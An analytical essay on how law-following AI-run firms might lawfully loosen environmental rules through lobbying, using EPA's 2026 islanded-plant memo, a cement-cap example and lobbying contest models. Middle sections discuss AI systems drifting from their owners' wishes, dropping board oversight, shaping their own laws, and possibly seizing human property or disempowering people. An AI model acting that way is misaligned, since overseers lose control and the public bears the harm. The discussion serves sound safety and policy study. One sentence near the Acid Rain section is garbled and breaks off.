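# How AI-run firms could lawfully weaken environmental protection through lobbying and influence

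## What makes an environmental harm legal, and what an AI-run firm is

Environmental law sets how much a person or firm may pollute, where, and on what conditions. Many of its rules are habitability protections, which keep air, water, climate, soil or ecosystems fit for human life. The firms that must obey these rules have long influenced them by lobbying legislators, sending evidence to agencies, paying for campaigns and bringing lawsuits, all of which are legal.

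Companies are handing more of their work to AI systems, and some legal scholars expect AI systems to run whole firms. Researchers have proposed law-following AI, a system designed to obey the law even when its operator orders otherwise. Such a system could obey every environmental rule and still help its firm get the rules changed. How much that matters depends on what makes pollution lawful and who can change that.

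### Who may harm whom

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it, such as smoke drifting from a factory onto its neighbours. *The Problem of Social Cost*, by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto an unfenced farm next door and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. Suppose the third steer would earn the rancher $2. If the rancher owes the farmer nothing, the rancher buys the steer and gains $2, the farmer loses $3, and together they are $1 poorer.

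The British economist Arthur Pigou saw such gaps as a reason for the state to step in. A Pigouvian tax, named after him, equals the damage. A $3 tax on the third steer would turn the rancher's $2 profit on it into a $1 loss, so the rancher would keep only two.

Coase thought that this approach assigned blame too early. Protecting the crop harms the rancher just as the cattle harm the farmer, so the law has to decide which of them may harm the other. He showed that if bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size whichever way the law decides. If the rancher is liable, adding a third steer brings in $2 but costs $3 in damages, so the rancher doesn't add it. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep that steer away, and the rancher will accept anything above $2. The herd stops at two in both cases, and the law changes only who pays whom.

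Bargaining has costs, as Coase went on to stress. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Smoke from one plant may reach a vast number of people in many trades. When a deal would cost more than it gains, nobody makes it, and the right stays where the law first put it. This part of Coase's argument matters most for pollution, because a firm that persuades the state to reassign the right to pollute gains something that its neighbours have no practical way of buying back.

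In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) describe the state as assigning entitlements, such as an entitlement to pollute or a conflicting entitlement to breathe clean air. If the state does not choose between them, the stronger party wins. They argue that even a state that appears to do nothing is making a choice, because leaving a loss on the victim protects the injurer from having to pay.

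Once the state has chosen who holds the entitlement, it can protect it in three ways. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price its holder accepts, so a neighbour whose right to clean air is protected this way can refuse the power company. A liability rule lets the company pollute provided it pays a sum set by a court or another public body, even if the neighbour would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the sale, as with a flat ban on a toxic discharge, which nobody downstream can waive for money. Calabresi and Melamed add that most real entitlements are protected by a mixture of these rules.

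Polluters can hold entitlements too. Under the Clean Air Act, an "allowance" authorises a power plant to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide in a given year. Congress had the government give plants most of these allowances for free, let the plants trade them, and from 2000 limited the yearly allocation for power plants to 8.90 million tons. Congress made sulphur dioxide emissions within that limit legal, although they still harm lungs and lakes.

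### The layers of environmental law

In the United States, at least seven kinds of decision affect whether a discharge is lawful, so a single text rarely settles the question. Different people control each kind of decision. The main federal body is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Layer | Who can change it | Example from air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states; the Supreme Court by interpretation | Whether private citizens may enforce federal law |
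| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | The definition of a "utility unit" |
| Agency rule | The agency, after public notice and comment; courts can strike the rule down | Carbon limits for power plants |
| Guidance | Agency officials, by memo or letter | EPA's reading of who falls under an existing rule |
| Permit | Usually a state or local agency, plant by plant | Emission limits for one gas plant |
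| Exemption | Whoever writes the statute, rule or permit that contains it | Older generators of 25 megawatts or less |
| Non-enforcement | Prosecutors and agency heads | A choice not to sue over a missing permit |

Officials cannot lawfully use a lower layer to contradict a higher one, but they can change the lower layers much faster. A guidance memo needs only an official's signature, while a rule can take more than a year to change. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026) recounts that the Obama administration issued carbon limits for power plants in 2015, the first Trump administration replaced them in 2019, and the Biden administration wrote new ones in 2024. In June 2025, EPA proposed to undo the 2024 limits. It published the final rule, a partial repeal, fifteen months later in September 2026, and opponents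 can still challenge it in court.

Permit disputes are often about how pollution sources are classified. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) describes one in San Antonio, where three advocacy groups gave notice in July 2026 that they would sue over two data-centre campuses. The groups say that the developers split two gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators among several permits for minor sources of pollution. The plants and generators would need a major-source permit if they were counted as one source, with stricter controls and a chance for the public to be heard.

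Non-enforcement differs from the other entries in the table because the harm stays illegal but goes unpunished. The Clean Air Act partly guards against this by letting private citizens sue polluters. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two environmental law groups sued the AI company xAI under the Act, alleging that it was running 57 gas turbines without air permits to supply a data centre in Memphis. In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit. It called the suit a threat to national security and argued that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, thinks the court is unlikely to accept this argument. If the court did accept it, the law would still require a permit, but nobody could enforce that requirement against the government's wishes.

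### The Acid Rain Program and data-centre power plants

A July 2026 memo shows how much can depend on guidance. Congress added the Acid Rain Program to the Clean Air Act in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. A plant in the programme must hold an acid rain permit, surrender an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, and monitor and report its emissions. By 2023, sulphur dioxide emissions were 96% below their 1995 level, though other rules for the power sector also contributed to the fall.

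Data-centre developers have begun building their own gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Engineers call a plant "islanded" if it has no link to the public grid. On 16 July 2026 Aaron Szabo, the EPA official in charge of air pollution, concluded in a memo that the programme does not cover islanded plants. His example was a planned gas plant of about 500 megawatts that would supply only the data centre next door. WilmerHale estimates that this is enough power for 375,000 to 500,000 homes.

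The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Released Guidance Exempting “Islanded” Power Generation from Acid Rain Program* (2026) explains EPA's legal argument, which depends on a series of definitions. The Acid Rain Program's rules apply to a utility's equipment if it serves a generator that produces electricity for sale. A device counts as a generator only if its owner had to report it, or would have had to, on Form 860, a Department of Energy form from 1990. That form describes an electric utility as a body supplying electricity "primarily for use by the public". A plant wired to one private data centre does not supply the public. On EPA's reading, its owner would never have had to list the turbines on the form, so they are not legally generators and the programme does not cover them.

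In its 27 July announcement, EPA (2026) called this the best reading of the Act. It also gave policy reasons, saying the guidance would let developers build faster and in more places, support American dominance in AI, and spare households the higher bills that come when data centres draw on the shared grid. The programme may apply if an islanded plant later connects to the grid.

Critics of the memo also argued from definitions. In *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), a letter of 4 September, lawyers from Earthjustice and the Natural Resources Defense Council asked EPA to withdraw it. They point out that the programme itself defines a utility as any person that sells electricity. The rules borrow only the idea of a generating unit from Form 860, and the form's narrower definition of an electric utility is expressly "for the purpose of this report".

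The critics have a good point about sales. EPA's announcement relies partly on the claim that islanded plants do not sell electricity, but in the memo's example a third party owns the data centre and presumably pays for its power. Under the statute, the only question is whether the generator "produces electricity for sale". EPA has a stronger argument on the reporting test, because whether an owner had to report a device does depend on who had to fill in the form. A court could rule for either side.

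Several experts told the environmental news outlet Grist, for *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act*, that the programme had never covered such plants. The plants' emissions are the same whether or not the experts are right, but the legal effect of the memo is different. If they are right, the memo only removed a doubt about the law, whereas if Earthjustice is right, EPA lifted a duty that Congress had imposed, without a vote or a public comment period.

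The practical stakes are narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Tim McLaughlin of Reuters opened his report by writing that such plants may escape "federal pollution laws", in the plural, but the memo deals with one programme. Other Clean Air Act requirements still apply, among them the permit that a large new source needs before construction. The marina of duties that falls away, as the lawyer Marina

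*EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities* (Thomas, 2026) lists the program's requirements as an acid rain permit, allowances, and monitoring, record-keeping and reporting.

The allowances are worth almost nothing. EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) shows that a single bidder bought all 125,000 current-year allowances in March 2025 at one cent each. At that price, a plant could have covered 100 tons of emissions for a dollar. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) lists no bids. The programme's nitrogen oxide limits apply to coal-fired plants, so a gas plant has no such limit to lose.

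The main loss is emissions monitoring. Plants in the Acid Rain Program generally have to measure their emissions continuously. Mindy Goldstein, who directs Emory University's environmental law programme, told Grist that states cannot require this outside the Acid Rain Program and one other programme that covers fewer states. Without this data, it will be harder for state agencies to write sound permits and for neighbours to prove violations.

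The memo may not last. EPA described it as less than final agency action, and WilmerHale notes that guidance issued without notice and comment is easier to challenge in court and easier for a later administration to reverse. States may also ask for more than the federal minimum. EPA lists the memo among several steps for data centres, including a proposal to redefine when construction begins.

### Lobbying, capture and bribery

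EPA wrote the memo because "several companies and states", which it did not name, had asked it to clarify the rules. Such requests are lobbying, which is contact with officials by an interested party, or someone it pays, to shape a law or decision. Lobbying is one form of lawful influence, which covers every way of changing the law that the law itself permits. Other forms include campaign spending, comments to agencies and lawsuits.

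Lawful influence differs from bribery and fraud in the means used. A company that writes to EPA with an honest argument for a narrow reading of a rule is lobbying. If it offers an official money to adopt that reading, it commits bribery. If it backs the argument with invented emissions data, or sends letters in the names of people who never wrote them, it commits fraud or impersonation. All of these could lead to the same memo and the same pollution. Campaign money comes closest to bribery. US law lets a donor support a candidate who already shares the donor's views but forbids trading money for a particular official act, and the two can look much alike from outside.

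Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, which can happen without any illegal act. It is hard to prove from one decision. EPA held a roundtable with the data-centre industry's trade association in January 2026 and in July issued guidance favourable to the industry. That is consistent with capture, but equally consistent with an elected administration openly doing what it had promised to do for AI.

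### AI-run firms

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the main decisions, regardless of who legally owns it. Few firms are close to that point, and the shift toward it is gradual. In an ordinary company today, staff use AI tools to draft letters, search regulations or write software, and people decide how to use the output. At a later stage, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without instructions for each one) carry out whole projects, and a manager approves the result. Later still, a person sets the goal, and the agents choose the projects and carry them out.

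In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) describes a start-up whose founder used AI agents in place of a founding team. One agent researched the market, another searched patent databases and built a prototype, and another prepared forecasts for investors. After the founder's first instructions, they worked without human oversight. Kolt presents the case as real but does not name the company, and he relies on a column in *Forbes*, so the case is weak evidence of how well such firms do. In a better-known trial in 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with people doing the physical work. The shop lost money, though that model is several generations behind those of late 2026. Neither case comes close to an AI system running a power company or a chemical plant.

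Kolt expects AI agents to comply with the law or break it, to use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and to help make law. He notes that they can already draft legislation. Helping to make law is the role that bears on environmental protection, and a firm does not have to be fully AI-run to use agents this way.

No AI system is itself a legal person, so it cannot own a plant, hold a permit or sign a contract in its own right. The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI in 2022 and 2024 respectively. But a company is a legal person, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system could act through one. Someone sets up a limited liability company, a common and flexible form of American business. Its operating agreement, the contract that governs it, commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The founder,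 who is the only member, then resigns. The company now has no human members but can still own property, make contracts and sue.

The weak point is that state laws commonly dissolve a company that stays without members for some months. Bayern replies that in some states the operating agreement can override this default, but other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a human owner who signs the papers and never interferes leaves the AI system with much the same control, and that arrangement needs no novel reading of company law. The Idaho and Utah statutes don't prevent it either, since the legal person is the company, not the AI system.

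Environmental law sometimes requires a human being. Under the Acid Rain Program's rules in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, the owners of every covered plant must appoint a "responsible natural person" who can legally bind them in all matters under the programme. Under EPA's July 2026 interpretation, the owners of an islanded plant no longer need to appoint one.

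## Why obeying the law does not settle what the law says

The owner of an islanded power plant who relies on EPA's July 2026 memo is following the law as the agency reads it. A law-following AI system could have asked for that memo, as several companies did, because a duty to obey the Clean Air Act does not rule out asking for the Act to be read more narrowly or changed.

### The argument, with an emissions cap

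Write L(t) for the law in force in year t. Each year, a law-following agent chooses among the acts that L(t) permits. Those acts include lobbying, which in the United States falls under the First Amendment right to petition the government. Lobbying helps to determine next year's law:

L(t+1) = F(L(t), a(t), x(t))

Here a(t) is what the agent does in year t, and x(t) is what everybody else does, including voters, judges and rival lobbyists. F is the political process that turns all this into new law. Law is called endogenous when, as here, the actors it restrains partly determine its content. Perfect obedience means that L(t) permits a(t) in every year. This condition compares each act with the law of the same year, and doesn't limit how much L(t+1) can differ from L(t). An agent can therefore obey the law forever while a particular protection disappears, as long as there is a lawful way to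 remove it. In American law there almost always is, and even the Constitution allows nearly all of its own text to be amended.

In an invented case, a state caps a cement works at 100 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and neighbours start to fall ill if emissions pass 200 tons. The AI system that runs the firm never breaks a rule. In year 1 it sends the state agency an accurate study of the jobs lost because of the cap, and the agency, after taking public comments, raises the cap to 150 tons. In year 2 the firm spends money, within legal limits, to support candidates who promise cheaper building materials. They win, and the new legislature sets the cap at 250 tons.

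| Year | Cap (tons) | Emissions (tons) | Lawful influence that year | Excess over the current cap | Excess over the year 1 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Study sent to the agency | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | Campaign spending | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | None | 0 | 150 |

An inspector would record no violations in any of the three years. By the third year, the plant emits 250 tons, two and a half times the state's original limit, and people nearby are getting ill. Emitting that much in year 1 would have been a serious violation.

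The argument shows only that a protection can be lost even when an AI system obeys the law, not how likely this is. Officials may reject the study, and residents may campaign for a lower cap. An obedient agent could just as well help to tighten the law, and a legislature may have good reasons to raise a cap, since some limits cost more than they save. The same has always been true of human managers. But neighbours cannot predict from a system's record of compliance how much smoke the law will permit in ten years.

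Firms can also change the law without asking anyone to amend it. Kolt cites *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman's book on American civil rights law. Employers responded to anti-discrimination statutes by writing policies and setting up grievance procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Employers thus did much to define what compliance meant, even though Congress had not changed the statutes. An AI-run firm could influence pollution law in much the same way by designing a monitoring plan that its whole industry then adopted.

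### What law-following AI constrains

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its principal (the person or firm instructing it) and the risk of getting caught is low enough.

They describe the duty to obey as a side constraint, a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, so the agent does not weigh a violation against the profit from it. If inspections were rare, a henchman running the cement works might emit 250 tons in year 1 despite the cap. A law-following system would have to get the cap raised first, which takes time and gives officials a chance to refuse. So the constraint protects the neighbours for as long as officials refuse to raise the cap.

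In older proposals for law-abiding machines, programmers would translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead expect agents to read statutes and cases in ordinary language, keep track of changes, and consult lawyers on hard cases. This keeps an agent's understanding of the law current, but it also means that the agent's constraints change whenever the law does. If a pollution cap rises from 100 tons to 150, the agent stops treating the 101st ton as forbidden on the day the change takes effect.

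The proposal may not cover pollution permits. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an AI agent should have to follow, but they put the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) ahead of more specialised fields, and an emissions limit in a state permit is highly specialised. They also think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest for AI systems that do government work, and they are less certain about private firms.

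Lobbying could also weaken their reason for choosing law as the constraint. They accept that many immoral acts are legal, but they prefer law to ethical values picked by an AI developer because they consider it more legitimate. Elected legislators make it, several bodies usually have to agree, and courts settle disputes about what it means. This legitimacy comes from the way people make the law, so if AI-run firms supplied most of the evidence, drafting and campaign money behind a statute, obeying it would show less respect for what citizens had decided.

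O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this problem when they consider how an agent should act if the law is unclear. They suggest that the agent could predict what a court would decide, but without assuming that it can change the outcome by bribing a judge, hiding evidence, lying under oath or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Unlike the other items, asking for a pardon is lawful, but they exclude it because a pardon doesn't affect whether the conduct was legal. That reason doesn't apply to lobbying, because once the legislature raises the cap, the extra emissions are legal.

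AI agents that obey the law also make control of the law more valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how every law-following AI system behaves by reinterpreting one rule, and they expect pressure on judges to grow as a result. They suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such cases first. The same concern applies to agencies and legislatures. When regulators set a new emissions limit, some human-run plants cheat, and others stay well below it to protect their reputation. If a thousand AI-run plants all emitted exactly what the law allowed, one change to the limit would change emissions at every plant.

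In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) call legal compliance a "lower bound" that other safety methods should add to. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but the cement example shows that the bound can drop. Kolt and colleagues also leave open whose law an agent should follow. The options include the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are located or where its developer is based. Depending on the answer, a firm might loosen its own legal constraints by moving.

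### Property rights for AI systems

Other proposals would give AI systems a stake in the legal order. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. They reason that a system that gains from trading with people year after year would lose those gains if it attacked them. Kolt thinks the plan could backfire, because legal recognition made corporations powerful enough to influence the law for their own, sometimes antisocial, ends, and AI systems with broad rights might do the same.

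In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems with property would end up defending everyone's property. If a group of AI systems considered seizing what humans own, each member would have to ask whether it would be next, because a seizure would show that ownership no longer protects anyone. Even those that kept their own property would find little to buy, since others would stop working and investing. Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour, but Assadi's argument would apply even if humans did no useful work and lived off what they owned.

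Assadi's main example is Alaska. Its wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it, since they would easily win a civil war. The law forbids the seizure, but Assadi concedes that they could change the law with a constitutional amendment stripping Alaskans of their rights. They hold back partly out of goodwill towards Alaskans but mostly, in Assadi's view, because they know that a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere and cause an economic catastrophe.

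As evidence, Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin gave up the policy within a few years. A world war and a civil war had also damaged the economy, so the episode cannot show how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

Assadi says the argument fails if one system becomes so capable that it needs nobody else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they can rob humans without fearing each other. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway software-driven jump in AI capability at 5 to 10%, and considers a slow merging of AI into the human economy more likely. The essay's clearest counterexample is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where European settlers took everything from a people with far less technology and lost nothing by it.

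Assadi does not discuss pollution, and the argument doesn't extend to it easily because it depends on a taking that other owners can see and fear. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so a law that allows more emissions doesn't take it from anyone in particular. Suppose the other 49 states left Alaskans' bank accounts alone and relaxed their own limits on greenhouse gases. The extra warming would thaw more of Alaska's frozen ground and crack roads and foundations, but no Alaskan would lose title to any property. An AI system with a factory in Ohio would have no reason to think that its factory would be taken next, and the factory might gain value under the looser limits.

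AI owners would have some reason to protect the environment, because floods damage data centres and many data centres need cooling water. An owner with enough coastal land might lobby for climate rules. But its interest would be limited to its own assets, and unlike a human owner, it could not be made ill by air pollution.

Respect for property can also work against habitability protections, because owners of polluting plants sometimes argue that a stricter limit takes their property. When Congress created sulphur dioxide allowances, it dealt with this by stating in the Clean Air Act that an allowance is not a property right, which left the government free to limit or cancel allowances later. If Congress had made them full property, every AI system that held some would have shared an interest in keeping the right to pollute.

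### Pollution as a boundary crossing

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a limit that does not depend on anyone owning the air. He described each person's rights over their body and belongings as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He treated this as a strict side constraint, meaning that a person may not cross one boundary even to prevent someone else from crossing several.

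Smoke that enters a neighbour's lungs crosses the boundary. Banning every such crossing would end most industry and transport, and no factory could get consent from everyone downwind. Nozick therefore accepted polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the pollution, and held that the victims should receive compensation, which Calabresi and Melamed would call a liability rule. His examples include aircraft noise, which lowers the value of homes near an airport.

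Nozick's constraint and law-following give different results for the cement works. In his view, a state has only the powers that individuals could have given it, so a vote to raise the cap does not remove a neighbour's right. The firm could still lobby for a 250-ton cap, because asking for a law crosses nobody's boundary, but it could not emit the extra 150 tons without paying for the harm.

This works best when the victims are few and easy to identify. Greenhouse gases come from a vast number of sources and harm people all over the world, many of them not yet born, so no firm can tell which people its own emissions hurt. A court or agency would have to decide who counts as a victim and how much each should get, and the firm could lobby over those decisions too.

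### AI systems that shape the law binding them

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay tested a language model on part of a corporate lobbyist's job and warned that lobbying could be an early channel for AI influence on law that no human intended. Nay saw law as useful for guiding AI systems because it records what people want, and worried that it would become a less reliable record if AI systems helped to write it. Nay also thought that firms would have an incentive to supervise AI lobbying work less and less.

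Kolt calls it "dizzyingly circular" to steer AI agents through law if the agents also help to make that law. In one of Kolt's hypothetical examples, an agent drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules because it trades online itself. In a real example, several Claude models helped to write the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, and in many cases supplied first drafts. That document is company policy, not law, and Anthropic's staff invited the help, so the example is limited evidence that agents will shape law. Kolt expects law and AI agents to keep changing each other, which Kolt calls coevolution, and fears that people could lose their say in the process. Lobbying can create the same circularity even if humans hold every public office, because the agents only have to influence the officials.

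*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies' political influence could keep growing without any AI system seeking power. People influence governments openly, through voting and protest. They also have influence because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence has mattered more than people realise, since no society has yet had to do without it. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would have growing wealth and a reason to spend it on policies that favoured automation, which would make them richer still. The paper concludes that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this.

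Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests how governments could lose a reason to protect clean air. Pollution makes workers ill, which reduces tax revenue, so even a government that cares little for its citizens has a reason to limit it. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose much of that reason. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil money and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It earns a great deal from oil but remains a democracy with strict environmental laws, perhaps because its democratic institutions came first. This suggests the outcome depends partly on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives.

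### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines where such pressures might end. In his scenario, companies adopt software to manage their staff. Firms that automate more make deals faster, so the others follow. In time, mostly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with one another and need nothing from the rest of the economy. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that it harms them. Eventually it uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

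In one version of the story, governments demand more detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or "fall behind in significance". The firms need not break any law or even lobby much, because governments compete for them. Critch stresses that the pattern does not depend on which company or country moves first, so removing one firm would not stop it.

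Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what the people they serve want), objected that the production web story assumes, without explaining, that the software running each firm would let its shareholders run out of oxygen. He argued that a firm that served its shareholders would work as hard to secure air as to secure electricity. He therefore sees the production web as a story about AI systems that fail their owners, and his remedy is to build systems that serve them.

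Critch replied that the failure lies in bargaining between firms. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks its plans with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the system to stop asking, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all firms keep the checks, but the boards never agree to do so, and antitrust law may hinder such an agreement. Each system has followed its instructions. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment.

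Christiano also doubted that a firm loses much by caring about people. He estimated that if an investor saved 95% of its income while the average was 99%, its share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is only about a third, which strengthens his argument.

Christiano's objection is strong against the story's ending, because owners would object to losing the oxygen supply, which would kill them too. It is weaker against ordinary pollution, because most environmental harm falls mainly on people other than the owners. Suppose a looser limit earns a firm $10 million and does $100 million of damage, spread evenly over a million people. Each person loses $100, including the firm's owner if the owner lives among them. An AI system that served this owner perfectly would lobby for the looser limit.

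In the same exchange, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a few large powers dominate the world economy and already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If AI advisers honestly told these powers' leaders that disaster was coming, he said, the leaders would have the means and the motive to prevent it. Shulman compared this motive to the one that has kept states from nuclear war, and contrasted it with the altruism that well-timed climate policy requires. His argument therefore applies to sudden threats to the leaders themselves, and much less to slow harms like climate change. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

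### Three readings of "obey the law"

The instruction to obey the law can mean obeying the law as it stands, the law as it stood on a fixed date, or the law's purpose. These three readings lead to different amounts of smoke from the cement works in year 3.

If "the law" means the law as it stands, the firm may emit 250 tons. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to work this way, and Kolt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law. This reading respects elected legislatures and includes new protections as soon as they take effect. Its weakness, shown in the table, is that the firm can help to change the limit and then obey the new one.

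Freezing the law at year 1 would hold the firm to 100 tons whatever the legislature did later. The firm could still lobby, since lobbying was legal in year 1, but a higher cap would not let it emit more. It might even lobby for stricter rules, because it would lose business to its competitors until they had to bear the same costs.

The choice of date would be hard to defend. A system frozen at the end of 2024 would still apply the carbon limits for power plants that EPA wrote that year and partly repealed in 2026, while one frozen a year earlier would never have applied them. A frozen system would also ignore a later ban on a chemical that scientists had just found to be toxic. Its designers could tell it to follow the stricter of the old and new laws, but then no legislature could correct a limit that turned out to be pointless. Old texts also fit new facts badly. The dispute over islanded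 power plants depends on a government form from 1990, when nobody was building gas plants for AI data centres.

If the cap exists to protect health, a firm that follows the law's purpose should stay below the 200 tons at which neighbours fall ill, even though the new cap allows 250. Kolt sees the attraction of an agent that respects the spirit of the law, and quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to maximise profit legally. Schneier expected it to find loopholes that people would never notice. An agent that followed the law's purpose would not use many of those loopholes. For example, it would not split one large power plant among several minor-source permits.

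Statutes often have more than one purpose. The Clean Air Act aims to promote "the public health and welfare and the productive capacity of its population", and a firm could cite productive capacity to argue for making more cement. Somebody has to rank these aims. If the AI system does it, it relies on its own values, which O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid by choosing law as the standard.

A later law can also have a new purpose. The legislature set the cap at 250 tons to make building materials cheaper, and a firm that emits 250 tons is serving that aim. If the legislature abolished the cap, there would be no purpose left to follow. A system that kept protecting the neighbours' health because the old statute had done so would in effect be treating that statute as still in force.

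## How much policy change lobbying buys

In the invented case, officials agreed both times to raise the cement works' cap. Real officials often refuse, and neighbours can lobby too. Economists have used models to work out how often a firm should expect to win, and lobbying records to measure the effect of its spending.

### A contest over one rule

Suppose a firm wants a legislature to loosen an emissions limit, and the people living nearby want to keep it. The firm produces x1 units of lobbying (meetings, studies, draft amendments) and the neighbours produce x2. In the standard lobbying contest, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, the firm wins with probability

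P1 = x1 / (x1 + x2)

A firm that lobbies three times as much as its neighbours therefore wins three times in four. Each unit of lobbying costs the firm c1 and the neighbours c2, and neither side gets its money back if it loses. Winning is worth V1 to the firm and V2 to the neighbours.

The firm adds lobbying until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the firm's expected gain, and the neighbours do the same:

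V1 · x2 / (x1 + x2)² = c1

V2 · x1 / (x1 + x2)² = c2

Dividing the first equation by the second gives x1/x2 = (V1/c1) / (V2/c2). Putting that ratio into the formula for P1 gives

P1 = (V1/c1) / (V1/c1 + V2/c2)

So the odds depend on each side's stake divided by its cost of lobbying. Halving a firm's cost of lobbying improves its odds as much as doubling its stake would. Each side spends its own stake multiplied by P1(1 − P1), so the share of its stake that it spends is highest when the contest is even and falls as the contest becomes more lopsided.

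In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) solve the contest for any number of rivals and show that some will not take part. Suppose two firms want incompatible rules, each worth $1 billion to the firm that wants it. A third party that wants a different rule and faces the same lobbying costs will spend nothing unless it has more than $500 million at stake. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in their survey of unequal contests, *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, credit Arye Hillman and John Riley with using this effect to explain why so few of the people a policy affects lobby on it.

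### One firm against a million residents

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to defend a shared interest because each member benefits from a victory whether or not they helped win it. Suppose a looser limit would earn a firm $1 billion and cost each of a million residents $5,000, and that a given amount of lobbying costs the same whoever buys it. Together, the residents would lose five times what the firm gains.

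The outcome depends on whether the residents act together. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) studies contests between groups whose members share the prize, and finds that at most one member of each group spends anything, ordinarily the one who gains most from winning. The same logic applies here, where every resident has a $5,000 stake. Once the residents' total lobbying reaches the point where another dollar is worth less than a dollar to any one of them, nobody adds to it, so the firm in effect faces one opponent with a $5,000 stake, however many residents there are.

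| | Residents act separately | Residents act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Stake behind the residents' lobbying | $5,000 | $5 billion |
| Firm's chance of winning | 99.9995% | 16.7% (one in six) |
| Firm's spending | About $5,000 | $139 million |
| Residents' total spending | 2.5 cents | $694 million |

A united campaign would cost each resident $694 and leave them thousands of dollars better off on average. But a resident who kept the $694 while the others paid would have an expected loss of less than a tenth of a cent, because one missing contribution would barely lower the campaign's chance of success. Every resident has the same incentive not to pay, so the campaign may never start.

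Real groups fall between these extremes. If an association represented 10,000 of the residents and spent as much as one person with their combined stake would, the firm would still win 95% of the time. The association would have to represent 200,000 residents for the odds to be even. Residents may also disagree, since some may work for the firm. Baik and Lee give the example of an airport, which brings jobs to some people and noise to others. In their model, people who expect to suffer may lobby against their own town's bid.

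Free riding also blocks the private deal that Coase described, because somebody would have to collect the money from a million people who would each prefer the others to pay.

The contest model leaves out elections. Voting takes little effort, so a legislator who lets a firm take $5,000 from each of a million constituents has reason to worry about the next election if those constituents notice the loss and know who caused it. The 99.9995% is therefore best read as the firm's chance of winning a dispute that voters never hear about.

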